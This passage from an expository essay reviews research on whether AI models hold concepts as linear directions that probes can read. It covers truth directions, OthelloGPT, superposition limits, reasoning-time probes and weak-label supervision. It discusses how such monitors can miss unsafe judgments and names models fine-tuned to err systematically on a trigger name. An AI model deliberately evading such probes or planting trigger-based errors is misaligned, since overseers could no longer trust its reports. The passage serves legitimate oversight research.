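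Their explanation also implies a limit, because an embedding keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of which words occur together. Roughly, a pattern's strength is the number of words it affects times the size of the effect. A season that shifts 500 words by 0.1 each has a strength of 50, while an obscure fault that shifts ten words by the same amount has a strength of 1. If the vectors have room only for patterns stronger than 5, they encode the season but not the fault. The experiment also left the month names in the text, so it removed only one kind of evidence about the months, not the concept itself.

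### How often a fact has to appear

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a model needs to represent facts linearly. They started with 25 factual relations, such as a country and its capital or a person and their mother, and dropped one because most of its answers were "Antarctica". For each relation, they tested whether a single linear map, Ws + b, could take the model's activations for the subject (s) to its activations for the answer. They estimated W and b from eight examples per relation.

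Their main score, causality, measures whether the map can be used to change the model's answer. For example, if the model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", the researchers use the map to calculate an edit to the activations for Miles Davis that is meant to make the model answer "guitar". Causality is the share of such edits that succeed. They then counted how often each subject and answer appeared together in the training data. For the OLMo models, they searched about two trillion tokens in their original training batches and tested eight checkpoints.

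Causality correlated strongly with the number of joint appearances (r = 0.82), and less with how often the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59) appeared alone. Average causality exceeded 0.9 above these thresholds:

| Model | Average joint appearances per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

It did not matter when in training a relation passed the threshold. Some relations already had a good linear map at the earliest checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens, because they had appeared often enough by then. A thousand appearances in two trillion tokens is one per two billion tokens, so the required frequency is low, and a larger training set would presumably let rarer facts reach the threshold. The smaller OLMo model needed more appearances than the larger one, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are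 too few to establish an effect of model size.

Linear maps formed "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the thresholds, so some relations took a linear form with fewer appearances. The paper's conclusion goes further than this finding allows by predicting no linear map below the threshold. Frequency may also be a proxy for another property, since the relations people mention most, such as countries and their largest cities, may be simpler in other ways.

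The relation between stars and their constellations is the most relevant to unfamiliar concepts, because each pair appeared together only about 21 times on average. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%. So the model knew most of the answers but did not hold them in one consistent linear form. If superhuman knowledge behaves like rare facts, a model could act on it reliably while a linear readout missed much of it.

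The comparison with the code reviewers is loose. Mentions of the relations here can be counted because each fact has a named subject and a named answer, which a danger with no name lacks. Merullo and colleagues also measured maps from one set of activations to another rather than probes for a property such as "unsafe". Their results suggest that rarer concepts are less likely to be linear, but none of their numbers would apply to unsafe code.

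### Where a truth direction comes from

A direction for "this statement is true" would be more useful to a supervisor than a direction for any single fact, since the supervisor could read it for every claim the model makes. Linear probes separate true from false statements in many language models. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that such directions arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements in text, and false statements near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely to add that the earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

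Their training data isolates this effect. Each example contains two facts, such as a capital city and a person's nationality. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise random answers replace both. A model that knows which case it is in can predict the second answer better, and when there are many possible answers the saving is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, small transformers developed a truth direction, but only after about 7,500 batches of training, whereas they had memorized the facts within about 1,000. When every example was true, the fully trained models did not develop one.

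In the smallest model, the direction arises from a comparison. The model adds a vector for the answer it predicts to a vector that cancels the answer in the text. The two cancel if the answers match, and otherwise leave a remainder whose direction depends on the particular fact. Suppose the result is (1, 0, 0) for every true statement, and (1, 1, −1) or (1, −1, 1) for false ones. No plane separates true from false, because the true point lies halfway between the false ones. The network then rescales each vector to the same length, as transformers routinely do. The true vector stays at (1, 0, 0), while the first entry of the false ones shrinks to 0.58. A threshold of 0.8 on the first entry now separates true from false for every fact.

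The same pattern appeared in small transformers trained on English sentences about one relation at a time. In Llama-3-8B, a probe separated true from false statements with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. When a prompt began with two false sentences, the correct answer to the next one was about 4.6 times less likely than when it began with two true sentences. Pushing the activations towards "true" tended to raise the probability of the correct answer again. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one of possibly several, and do not expect large models to work exactly this way.

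Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, about 2% of the events were marked as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both marked false twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reports that a strike did not go ahead, the strike is marked false, so the clustering may only reflect articles about things that did not happen.

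The hypothesis predicts that text gives a model no reason to include claims under its truth direction if no writer could tell whether they are true. If careful and careless writers are equally likely to get a question wrong, knowing the right answer does not help the model predict the surrounding sentences.

A truth direction might still cover claims the model has never seen, because the mechanism compares a statement with what the model predicts, and a model can make predictions about such claims. But in this work "true" means the answer that appears most often in the training data. If most papers describe a contaminated cell line as breast cancer, a model trained on them learns to predict that description, and a new paper that repeats the mistake scores as true. Such a truth direction is close to the human simulator of Christiano and colleagues. A strong model might infer from the data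 in the papers that the cells are of another type. But training on ordinary text would mainly reward it for predicting what the papers call them, so its truth direction might not use the better answer.

### Withholding examples from the training text

A more direct approach is to leave a concept out of the training text and then look for it in the model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the posts' share of the total from 0 to 25% in steps of five points, and trained two models with different random seeds at each share. They then fitted linear probes for toxicity to the output of each of the model's 384 attention heads, using 8,960 texts that people had labelled.

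The probes were slightly more accurate on average in the model trained on data that was 25% 4chan posts than in the model trained on filtered text with none. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. The first model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes. Of the 50 words closest to the best probe's direction, about 11 were toxic for the first model and about 6 for the second.

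So a concept can be nearly as easy to read from a model that has seen few examples of it. The filtered text still contained some toxicity, though, and must have included plenty of discussion of insults, prejudice and harassment. The experiment removed many direct examples but left indirect traces of the concept, much as deleting sentences that name two months left traces of the seasons. Text would contain neither examples nor traces of a concept that nobody has.

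When a concept is rare in the training data, the quality of its direction may suffer more than the probes' accuracy suggests. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers on artificial sequences, and the models had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions. The directions of rare features overlapped more with those of other features, and the overlap fell sharply as a feature became more common. When researchers try to steer a model by pushing its activations along a direction, the push also disturbs any features that direction overlaps with. Up to a point, adding 4chan posts to the training data made the language models easier to steer away from toxic output, even though it made them more toxic without steering.

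*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text from either of two large training sets made a language model worse at identifying toxicity and less likely to produce it. Removing text that a filter rated as low quality also made the model worse at identifying toxicity. These results concern the model's answers, not its activations, but they suggest the same conclusion as the probe results.

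A sharper test would also remove the traces, for example by using a training cut-off date. Researchers could train one model on text and code from before 2018 and another on material that includes the years after Spectre became public. They could then fit the same probe to both, using today's knowledge of which programs the attack can exploit, and test it on programs of a different kind. If the older model did as well as the newer one, the direction must have formed without anyone writing about the danger. The test would need a baseline, such as a probe that sees only simple patterns in the code, because a probe fitted with hindsight can construct a concept from features that the model represents for other reasons.

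### Skill that does not come from text

AlphaZero, the protein models and the Othello model were trained without any writing about the familiar concepts that researchers found in them, so models don't need such writing to learn these concepts. It is enough that the concepts help a model predict its data or win its games.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards instead of text. Networks that choose among actions usually score them the way a language model scores tokens, so the argument about final activations still applies. A concept appears in those activations only if it changes how likely the model is to take some action, and over training it will do so if it affects the reward. For example, a model rewarded for writing programs that pass a set of tests benefits from tracking anything that makes the tests fail. If the tests check only a program's output, a program that leaks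 a password through its timing earns the same reward as one that does not, so the reward does not train the model to distinguish them. The model could become far better than its supervisors at writing programs that pass the tests and still learn nothing about timing leaks from its rewards.

Most language models that reason well are now trained first on text and then with reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell which stage produced a given direction. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 models, which had both kinds of training, but the concepts they tested, such as plurals, verb tenses and capital cities, were ones the models would have learned from text. Testing Burns and colleagues' worry would require a skill that the model acquired only during reinforcement learning, and probes for the concepts behind that skill, fitted before and after the model learned them. Burns and colleagues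 could not separate the two stages in their chess experiments either, because the models' pretraining data included chess games.

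## Do superhuman judgments take a linear form?

Even if training rewards a model for tracking a concept, the model may store it in some form other than a direction, or store a closely related concept that a supervisor would not think to ask about. The best-studied example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned Othello from lists of moves.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and opposing discs caught in a line between two of the mover's own discs change colour. OthelloGPT, built by Li, Hopkins and colleagues in 2022, was trained only on move sequences such as "D3, E3", with no description of the board, and learned to predict which moves would be legal next. Li and colleagues could still recover the state of each square from its activations with a small non-linear probe. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*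 (2025) puts that probe's error at 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on a network with random weights. Linear probes did badly, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board non-linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same network but changed the labels from "black, white or empty" to "mine, yours or empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. This raised the accuracy of linear probes from 62–75% to 99%. The new probes reached 91% even at the earliest layer, compared with 62% for always guessing each square's most common state.

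This is because a disc's colour, c, is the product of its ownership, o, and whose turn it is, t. Here o is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, t is +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is, and c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one.

| Owner (o) | To move (t) | Colour (c = o·t) |
|---|---|---|
| mover (+1) | Black (+1) | black (+1) |
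| mover (+1) | White (−1) | white (−1) |
| opponent (−1) | Black (+1) | white (−1) |
| opponent (−1) | White (−1) | black (+1) |

Suppose the network stores o and t as directions. Any linear readout of the two has the form a·o + b·t + s, for some constants a, b and s. To see how well it tracks colour, average its product with c:

E[(a·o + b·t + s)·o·t] = a·E[t] + b·E[o] + s·E[o·t],

because o² and t² always equal 1. If both owners are equally common, both players are equally often on the move, and the two facts are independent, then all three averages are zero. Every linear readout is then uncorrelated with colour, although o and t together determine it exactly.

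The colour probes still reached 75%, probably because they could detect empty squares. On average over a full game, a little under half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed randomly on the rest would score about 73%. *How High Is 0.6?* (Pranjal Garg, 2026) makes a stricter comparison by calculating the accuracy possible from knowing only who placed each disc and ignoring later flips. This baseline reaches 80% for black and white, above the linear probe's 74%. For "mine" and "yours" it reaches 81%, far below the linear probe's 99%, so that probe must also be detecting flips.

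The black and white labels were all correct, so a supervisor with perfect labels can still miss knowledge that the model holds in a very simple form. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, since black and white seem the natural terms to a person looking at the board. These terms are of little use to the network, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the mover. Some of the network's attention components attend only to the mover's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's.

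The choice of examples can hide the problem, because "black" and "mine" refer to the same discs on Black's turns. A supervisor who labeled only positions with Black to move would get a nearly perfect probe for black discs, but on White's turns it would misclassify almost every black disc as white.

The code reviewers could run into the same problem wherever a judgment depends on whether two things agree, such as whether a program releases the lock it takes. The single number that gave the diamond's position on a corridor failed for a related reason.

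Whether a representation looks linear also depends on which concept we take it to represent. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of physics with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Since gravity depends on squared distance, the second description may suit the model better.

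### What the Othello directions are used for

OthelloGPT relies on its ownership directions. When Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations to turn one of "yours" into "mine", the predicted legal moves changed to match the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the push. The directions also seem to be the only linear copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that after these directions were removed from the activations, a newly trained linear probe did no better than chance. So a supervisor who missed these directions could not have found the board along other directions.

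Late in the game, the network often identifies the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where all 64 squares become readable. This starts around the thirtieth move and grows more common as the board fills. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But changing the board directions still changed the predictions in late positions. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, and a probe for the board captures only one of them.

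Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares, are separate. They fitted a probe with one vector per square and one per state, which it combines to predict whether a given square holds a given state. It matched the 99% accuracy of ordinary linear probes, whose directions can be calculated from its parameters. They suggest that directions may be projections of a richer structure.

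Their probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes, but most of this reduction is not evidence of structure, because three probabilities that add up to 1 need only two directions per square, which cuts the linear probes to 65,536. The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence, because it mirrors the rows and columns of the board. A list of separate directions would omit this arrangement, although each square would still be readable.

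### Room to store and room to read

A model may also have too few neurons to make every concept linearly readable. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng show that reading m features linearly, with up to k present at once, takes at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) neurons, while non-linear reading takes on the order of k·log(m/k).

If a model has a million features and 20 are active on any one input, the lower bound for linear reading is about 1,440 neurons, while about 220 are enough for non-linear reading. With 200 active features, the figures are about 64,000 and 1,700. Large language models have thousands of neurons per layer, so a model could hold a million features, with 200 active at once, in a form that a non-linear decoder could read but a linear probe could not. These figures leave out constants that the theorems do not specify, so they show how the requirements scale and are not predictions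 for any actual layer.

The version of the bound for numerical features applies only if the tolerated error exceeds √5·k^(3/2)/√m, which is 0.2 for k = 20 features out of m = 1,000,000. The version for yes-or-no features, which are read with a threshold as in a linear probe, only requires k to be less than √m, which is 1,000 here.

The difficulty comes from interference between features. A probe for one feature should score 1 when that feature is present, but it also responds slightly to others. The proof shows that in a small layer these responses can add up:

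1. Record how strongly each probe responds to each feature in a table, with the probe's response to its own feature on the diagonal and scaled to 1. This table is a matrix whose rank cannot exceed the number of neurons.
2. A large matrix with 1s on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere must have a high rank. If the layer has too few neurons, any large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than 1/k.
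3. Since every large group contains such a pair, there must be many of them. Counting them shows that some probe is disturbed this strongly by at least 2k features, and at least k of those push its score the same way.
4. When those k features are present together, they push the score by more than 1, as much as the probe's own feature would.

A non-linear decoder can discount the interference by looking for the smallest set of features that accounts for the whole vector.

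The bound requires every probe to work on every combination of features, including the worst, but ordinary inputs usually cause less interference. Two random directions in 1,440 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.026. Twenty interference terms of that size add up to 0.53 if they all have the same sign, but to only about 0.12 if their signs are random. A probe could therefore work on nearly all ordinary programs and fail on a rare combination, which is a serious limitation for reviewers who worry about programs written to get past them.

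There is also some reason to expect these concepts to be linearly readable. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of activations and passes it through a simple function, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that this gives it no real advantage over a linear probe. So a feature has to be linearly readable for the next layer to use it in a single step. But the next layer has a limited number of neurons, so it can use only some features this way, and the rest can stay compressed until a later layer uses them. A concept the model uses just before answering is therefore more likely to be linearly readable than one it only stores.

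### Circles, spirals and rings

Lee and colleagues list features that researchers have found in shapes other than straight lines. Days of the week and months lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Several models represent numbers on a spiral when adding two-digit numbers, and Llama 3 70B represents the chemical elements on a spiral too. A GRU, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, stores a token's position in concentric rings.

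These shapes differ in how much they obstruct a linear probe. If the seven days are points on a circle, a straight line can cut off any run of neighbouring days, so "is it Tuesday?" and "is it the weekend?" are both linearly available, but "is it Monday, Wednesday or Friday?" is not. No single direction gives the day, but moving the activations around the circle changes a model's answers to questions such as "what is two days after Monday?" in the expected way, so the model uses the circle. Concentric rings are a worse problem because the inner ring lies entirely within the outer one, so no line can separate them.

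Researchers recognized the circles easily because everyone knows that Monday follows Sunday. A superhuman concept could have an equally regular shape that nobody knows to look for, and a search for single directions would find only parts of it.

The 2026 papers draw different lessons from these findings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* treats the circle as compatible with a broader kind of linearity. The days occupy a plane instead of a line, and a plane stays a plane under any invertible linear change of coordinates. A claim that a concept is linear should therefore state how many dimensions the concept takes up. Lee and colleagues conclude that whether the hypothesis is true in general is not a well-defined question. They also find it puzzling that the theory of why directions form is mostly about the final layer, where non-linear shapes have turned up most often.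 They say nobody can yet explain why a feature is linear in one setting but not in another.

A supervisor could allow for such shapes by training a more flexible readout. One that multiplies pairs of activations could recover a disc's colour from ownership and turn. But OthelloGPT's activations have 512 entries, so this readout would need weights for 131,328 products, while a linear one needs only 512 weights. It would need many more labels, and it would be better able to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, which would reduce the misfit and therefore the guaranteed gain.

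### Judgments that take work

A model may reach a judgment only after a long process, as AlphaZero does when it searches before choosing a move. Language models often do this kind of work in a chain of thought before answering. A direction for the judgment might then be absent until the model finishes this work.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied artificial puzzles in which the model follows rules to choose among several named candidates. Llama-3.1-8B got 18% right when it answered immediately, which is chance, and 51% when it reasoned first. Qwen3.5-4B solved 99% with reasoning, but a probe at the end of the question identified its eventual answer only 18% of the time, again chance. The probe's accuracy was still 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the model's conclusion, then rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token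 before.

That late rise may reflect only which word is coming next. To check, Han and colleagues examined activations from just before the model named a candidate other than its final answer. A probe trained on these activations to predict the next name was right 97% of the time, while one trained to predict the final answer was right 22% of the time (chance was 19%). When they planted an artificial signal for the final answer, the second probe detected it even at a tenth of full strength, so the probe was not simply too weak to find a signal of that kind.

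This fits the equation that relates a model's final activations to its next-token probabilities. The equation guarantees a direction for any verdict, such as "unsafe" rather than "safe", at the moment the model states it. But that direction only shows which verdict the model states, which the reviewers could have read anyway, and it exists even when the verdict is false.

Han and colleagues also found a case where the final answer was easy to read. On general-knowledge multiple-choice questions, a probe on Qwen3-8B that could use all the reasoning so far read the final answer much better than the next name. The model, the task and the probe all differed from the first experiment, so the cause of the different result is unclear. Han and colleagues mention that Boppana and colleagues (2026) could read answers to easy multiple-choice questions early in the reasoning, while Xu and colleagues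 (2026) could read precise answers only one or two steps before the end. One plausible explanation is that a model can recall some answers but has to work out others. It would usually have to work out a judgment about a million lines of new code.

### Reading whether the reasoning will succeed

Whether a model will answer correctly seems to become readable before the answer does. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, fitted linear probes to Qwen3-8B as it worked on 1,500 mathematics problems. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted eventual success with an AUROC of 0.84. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) similarly reports that the correctness of an intermediate answer is readable before the model writes that answer, and is most clearly readable just before.

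Much of David's early signal could reflect problem difficulty. Half the problems came from the two easiest levels, where the model solved 85%, and half from the two hardest, where it solved 32%. Knowing only which half a problem came from would give an AUROC of about 0.77. Within each half, the probe scored 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, so it detects more than which half a problem came from, though difficulty also varies within each half. The model also had to finish within 512 tokens, so the probe may partly predict which problems need long solutions. A reviewer could use such a signal to decide when to distrust a model, but it doesn't show whether a given program is safe.

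In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) made the search explicit by training a 3-million-parameter model on a puzzle in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack when an attempt fails. To make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, it tries 6 × 75 = 450, backtracks, and finds 10 × 50 − 75. Linear probes predicted the correctness of the final answer increasingly well as the search went on, reaching an AUROC of about 0.94 at the end.

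The probes distinguished two kinds of correctness, whether the target can still be reached from the current numbers and whether the final answer will be right. Even in the parts of the network where the directions for these were closest, they were about 60 degrees apart. A supervisor who asks for "correct reasoning" without saying which kind they mean could get either, or a mixture.

Pushing the activations along these directions did not reliably improve the model's search, even with vectors that Nwadike and colleagues had optimized to make correct answers more likely. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that the vector that reads a feature can be nearly perpendicular to the vector that writes it, which could explain the failure. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since Nwadike and colleagues also tried pushing along the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect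 searches, which should be closer to the writing vector. The model may not use the signal, in which case reviewers could still read it but would have less reason to expect it to survive further training.

### One direction per question

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found directions that lead a model to the right answer, but each works for only one question. They had two models reason through questions from 25 tasks. Then they copied activation vectors from the reasoning, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Some vectors made the model answer correctly and others did not. For each question, they combined the averages of the two groups into a direction and turned the model's activations to point along it before it answered.

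| | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Direction for each question | Average direction for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 69% | 85% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% | 77% | 86% | 50% |

The high scores are less impressive than they look because the researchers used the correct answers to sort the vectors. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", any vector that makes the model say "yes" counts as a success. The last column matters more to a supervisor, because a linear probe needs one direction that works for many inputs, and the average direction for a task did no better than using no direction at all.

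A linear probe could predict which vectors from the reasoning would lead to a correct answer, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen on new questions from the same task. The averages fell to 0.65 and 0.62 between tasks of different types, such as arithmetic and causal reasoning. So a model's vectors may have something in common when its reasoning leads to a correct answer, even if the answers themselves do not lie along a common direction.

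### Where the readout should go

If the model forms a judgment only by reasoning, then the input x in the weak-to-strong theorems has to include that reasoning. Realizability could then hold for a readout placed after the analysis even if it fails for one placed right after the program. But the activations after the analysis can differ between runs on the same program, and a readout can be no better than the reasoning before it, so if the model overlooks the flaw, the activations may not represent that flaw at all.

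If a model runs a test and the log shows a crash, a direction for "unsafe" may appear as soon as the model reads the log, but reviewers can read the log too. They need more help when the conclusion depends on thousands of small observations, none of them decisive. A transformer computes a separate activation vector for every token, so it can leave these observations spread over many vectors and combine them by attention only when it needs them. A probe on one vector would then miss the judgment until the model combines them, which it may not do until it writes its verdict. A probe that reads every position, like the one Han and colleagues used on Qwen3-8B, might find the judgment earlier, but it could also more easily compute a judgment that the model never made.

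## Can labels from someone who lacks the concept find its direction?

Even if the strong model represents the reviewers' judgment as a direction that a probe can read, the reviewers still have to find that direction, usually by fitting a readout to their labels. The misfit theorem doesn't settle whether this works, because it allows any labels.

### Labels unrelated to the target

The same student can learn any combination of e₁ and e₂, two unrelated properties of a program. Here the target is e₁, so realizability holds exactly, and the labels are e₃, a third property unrelated to the other two. The student's best approximation of e₃ is zero, so it learns to answer zero for every program. Its error is 1, the supervisor's error is 1² + 1² = 2, and the misfit is 1. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by 1, as the theorem guarantees, but the student has learned nothing about the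 target.

The student's connection to the target can come only from the labels. For a linear readout, the part of the labels that the student fails to reproduce, y − s, has an average product of zero with everything the student can express. If the target g is expressible, then ⟨y − s, g⟩ = 0, and so ⟨s, g⟩ = ⟨y, g⟩. When g has an average square of 1, the student's error is

‖s − g‖² = 1 + ‖s‖² − 2⟨y, g⟩.

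If the labels are uncorrelated with the target, the student's error is at least 1, which is what it would get by always answering zero. If the correlation is negative, the student learns something closer to the opposite of the target. So the labels have to correlate positively with the target for the student to learn it, even when the target is linearly available.

A small correlation with the concept can be enough in principle. If the labels are 0.1e₁ + e₃ and the student cannot express the large error e₃, it learns 0.1e₁, which has the wrong scale but ranks every program correctly.

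### How many weak labels it takes

When labels are limited, the size of the correlation between the labels and the target matters a lot. Suppose the target and the labels are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each label is right with probability p, independently of everything else about the program. The correlation is then ρ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Suppose also that the d entries of the activations are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A simple way to estimate the direction is to multiply each activation vector by its label and average over n examples.

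1. Correct labels would make this average settle on a vector along the target direction, with a length of roughly 1. Random errors shrink that length to roughly ρ.
2. Each entry of the average also has a chance error of about 1/√n, because it averages n numbers of size about 1. Over d entries, these errors form a vector of length about √(d/n).
3. The signal matches the chance error when ρ = √(d/n), which gives n = d/ρ².

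At that point the estimate is still about 45 degrees off. Ten times as many labels reduce the error to about 18 degrees. The table gives d/ρ² for a layer with 4,096 entries and for a case where pretraining has already narrowed the search to 128 dimensions, as in Awano and Suzuki's simulation.

| Labels right | Correlation ρ | Examples, 4,096 dimensions | Examples, 128 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
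| 52.5% | 0.05 | about 1.6 million | about 51,000 |
| 60% | 0.2 | about 100,000 | 3,200 |
| 75% | 0.5 | about 16,000 | about 500 |

A better method could improve the constants but not the dependence on ρ², because a label that is right 52.5% of the time carries only about 0.0018 bits about the true answer, and specifying a direction in 4,096 dimensions takes thousands of bits. If a reviewer needed ten minutes per program, 1.6 million labels would take more than 130 working years. A small model could produce them with much less labor, but somebody would first have to know that its labels were better than chance. Distinguishing 52.5% accuracy from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 labels known to be correct.

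The estimate also depends on the errors being random. Suppose reviewers label programs by the real danger 5% of the time, by whether the code looks untidy 50% of the time, and at random otherwise. If untidiness is unrelated to safety, their labels are still right 52.5% of the time. With more labels, the random guesses average out and the estimate approaches 0.05 times the danger direction plus 0.5 times the untidiness direction, which is 84 degrees from the danger direction. If the activations follow a bell curve in every direction, a probe along this estimate labels about 53% of programs correctly, however many examples the reviewers supply.

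A person who lacks the concept is likely to make patterned errors, because they will judge by some other feature. Supervisor models also make patterned errors. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?* studies supervisors trained on data in which one group of examples was rare, so a shortcut that works for the majority can fail for that group.

### Directions that agree on every case the supervisor can label

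Training only on cases that people can judge with confidence removes the errors but doesn't determine the direction uniquely. A thousand labelled programs span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, so adding a vector from the remaining 3,096 to the probe wouldn't change its score on any of those programs.

More labels of the same kind may not help. Suppose one entry of the activations, h₁, is 1 for familiar dangers and 0 otherwise, and another, h₂, is 1 for an unfamiliar danger and 0 otherwise. If no program the reviewers can judge contains the unfamiliar danger, the directions (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) give identical scores on all the labelled programs. On a program with only the unfamiliar danger, they give 0, 1 and −1. A linear probe trained by gradient descent from zero would learn (1, 0), because its weights change only along activations it has seen. It would therefore rate that program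 safe. The probe would do better if the model combined both dangers in one variable, which narrow elicitation also requires.

Two arguments from online discussion of Christiano and colleagues' report are meant to show how hard it is to get from easy cases to hard ones automatically. One assumes a method that takes a finite set of easy cases and returns a reporter that never wrongly answers "yes" and correctly answers "yes" to at least one case outside the set. Anyone with such a method could add the new cases to the easy set and run it again. If training could always produce a predictor that computes something useful for the larger set, the process could stop only when it had covered every case.

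That would be surprising from a narrow dataset, because some of the later cases would force people to revise their concepts, and how they revise them depends on what they value. For example, an operation could replace a dog with its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog would look healthy but starve, because no food on Earth could sustain it. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Labels for dogs and diamonds that have only been moved or turned around do not show that mirroring matters for one and not the other, and a person who had never heard of molecular handedness would not think to ask whether it does.

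Critics replied that repeating the process cannot create information. If the easy labels determine the answer to a hard case, a single round of good inference could also find it. If they do not, no method could offer the guarantee. The process can also continue forever without reaching a hard case. For example, a reporter that can judge essays of up to 100,000 characters could keep extending its range by deleting trailing spaces from slightly longer essays. Other critics pointed out that a reporter can be useful even if it answers "ambiguous" for strange cases, since people could then choose plans whose outcomes are clear.

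The proposers had no formal proof of impossibility. They also resisted a simpler argument, that two worlds can agree on every easy case and differ on a hard one, because it seemed to rule out learning to tell cats from dogs as well. That objection is fair about what usually works, but the simpler argument still counts against any guarantee.

The other argument, from logic, is that a set of sentences usually has many interpretations that make all of them true. Training a reporter on people's answers in effect selects an interpretation of the model's activations that makes those answers true, and that interpretation may link the word "diamond" to something else entirely. Two people learning each other's languages can correct bad translations, but the reporter gets no such corrections from the model. More data and a penalty on complexity would eliminate interpretations that work by coincidence,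 but not one that, like the human simulator, reproduces the teachers' mistakes.

A linear probe has far fewer ways to misinterpret a model than an arbitrary reporter does. With 4,096 weights, it can generally fit any labelling of 4,096 programs, so a perfect fit on that many shows nothing. A perfect fit on 100,000 varied programs would be strong evidence that the direction tracks something closely tied to the labels. But the direction could still track a property that coincides with the target only on programs people can judge. The proposed remedy is to train the reporter on experts' readings of the network's parts and to follow each representation from when it first forms. This requires experts who can already recognize the concept.

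### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

Experiments can show which of the many fitting directions training tends to find. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could usually still recover the correct answer from the middle layers. The best recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between contexts where the model answered truthfully and contexts where it did not. The probes also worked on problems harder than those used to train them. However, the models could already answer correctly before the researchers trained these artificial errors into them.

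Later work used ordinary tasks. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of training on hard questions a model gets from easy ones:

(accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) ÷ (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training).

All three accuracies are on hard questions. If accuracy is 66% after training on easy questions, 50% with no training and 70% after training on hard questions, the score is 16/20, or 80%. Across school and college science, trivia and arithmetic word problems, the score was usually between 70% and 100%. It stayed high with linear classifiers on frozen activations, with several model sizes, and with seven measures of hardness, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Training on easy data sometimes worked better than training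 on hard data, because people label hard questions less accurately. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has about questions of every level of hardness. They also saw signs that performance declines when the training and test questions differ enough in hardness.

Other results are less favourable. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles, the models shifted towards doing well on easy puzzles and underperformed on hard ones. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2026), Kordi and colleagues ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had answered them, rather than by human opinions of difficulty, and found that neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent improvements across the full range of difficulty. The results may conflict partly because questions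 that are hard for people need not be hard for a model. What people find hard determines what a supervisor can label, but whether the training carries over probably depends more on what is hard for the model.

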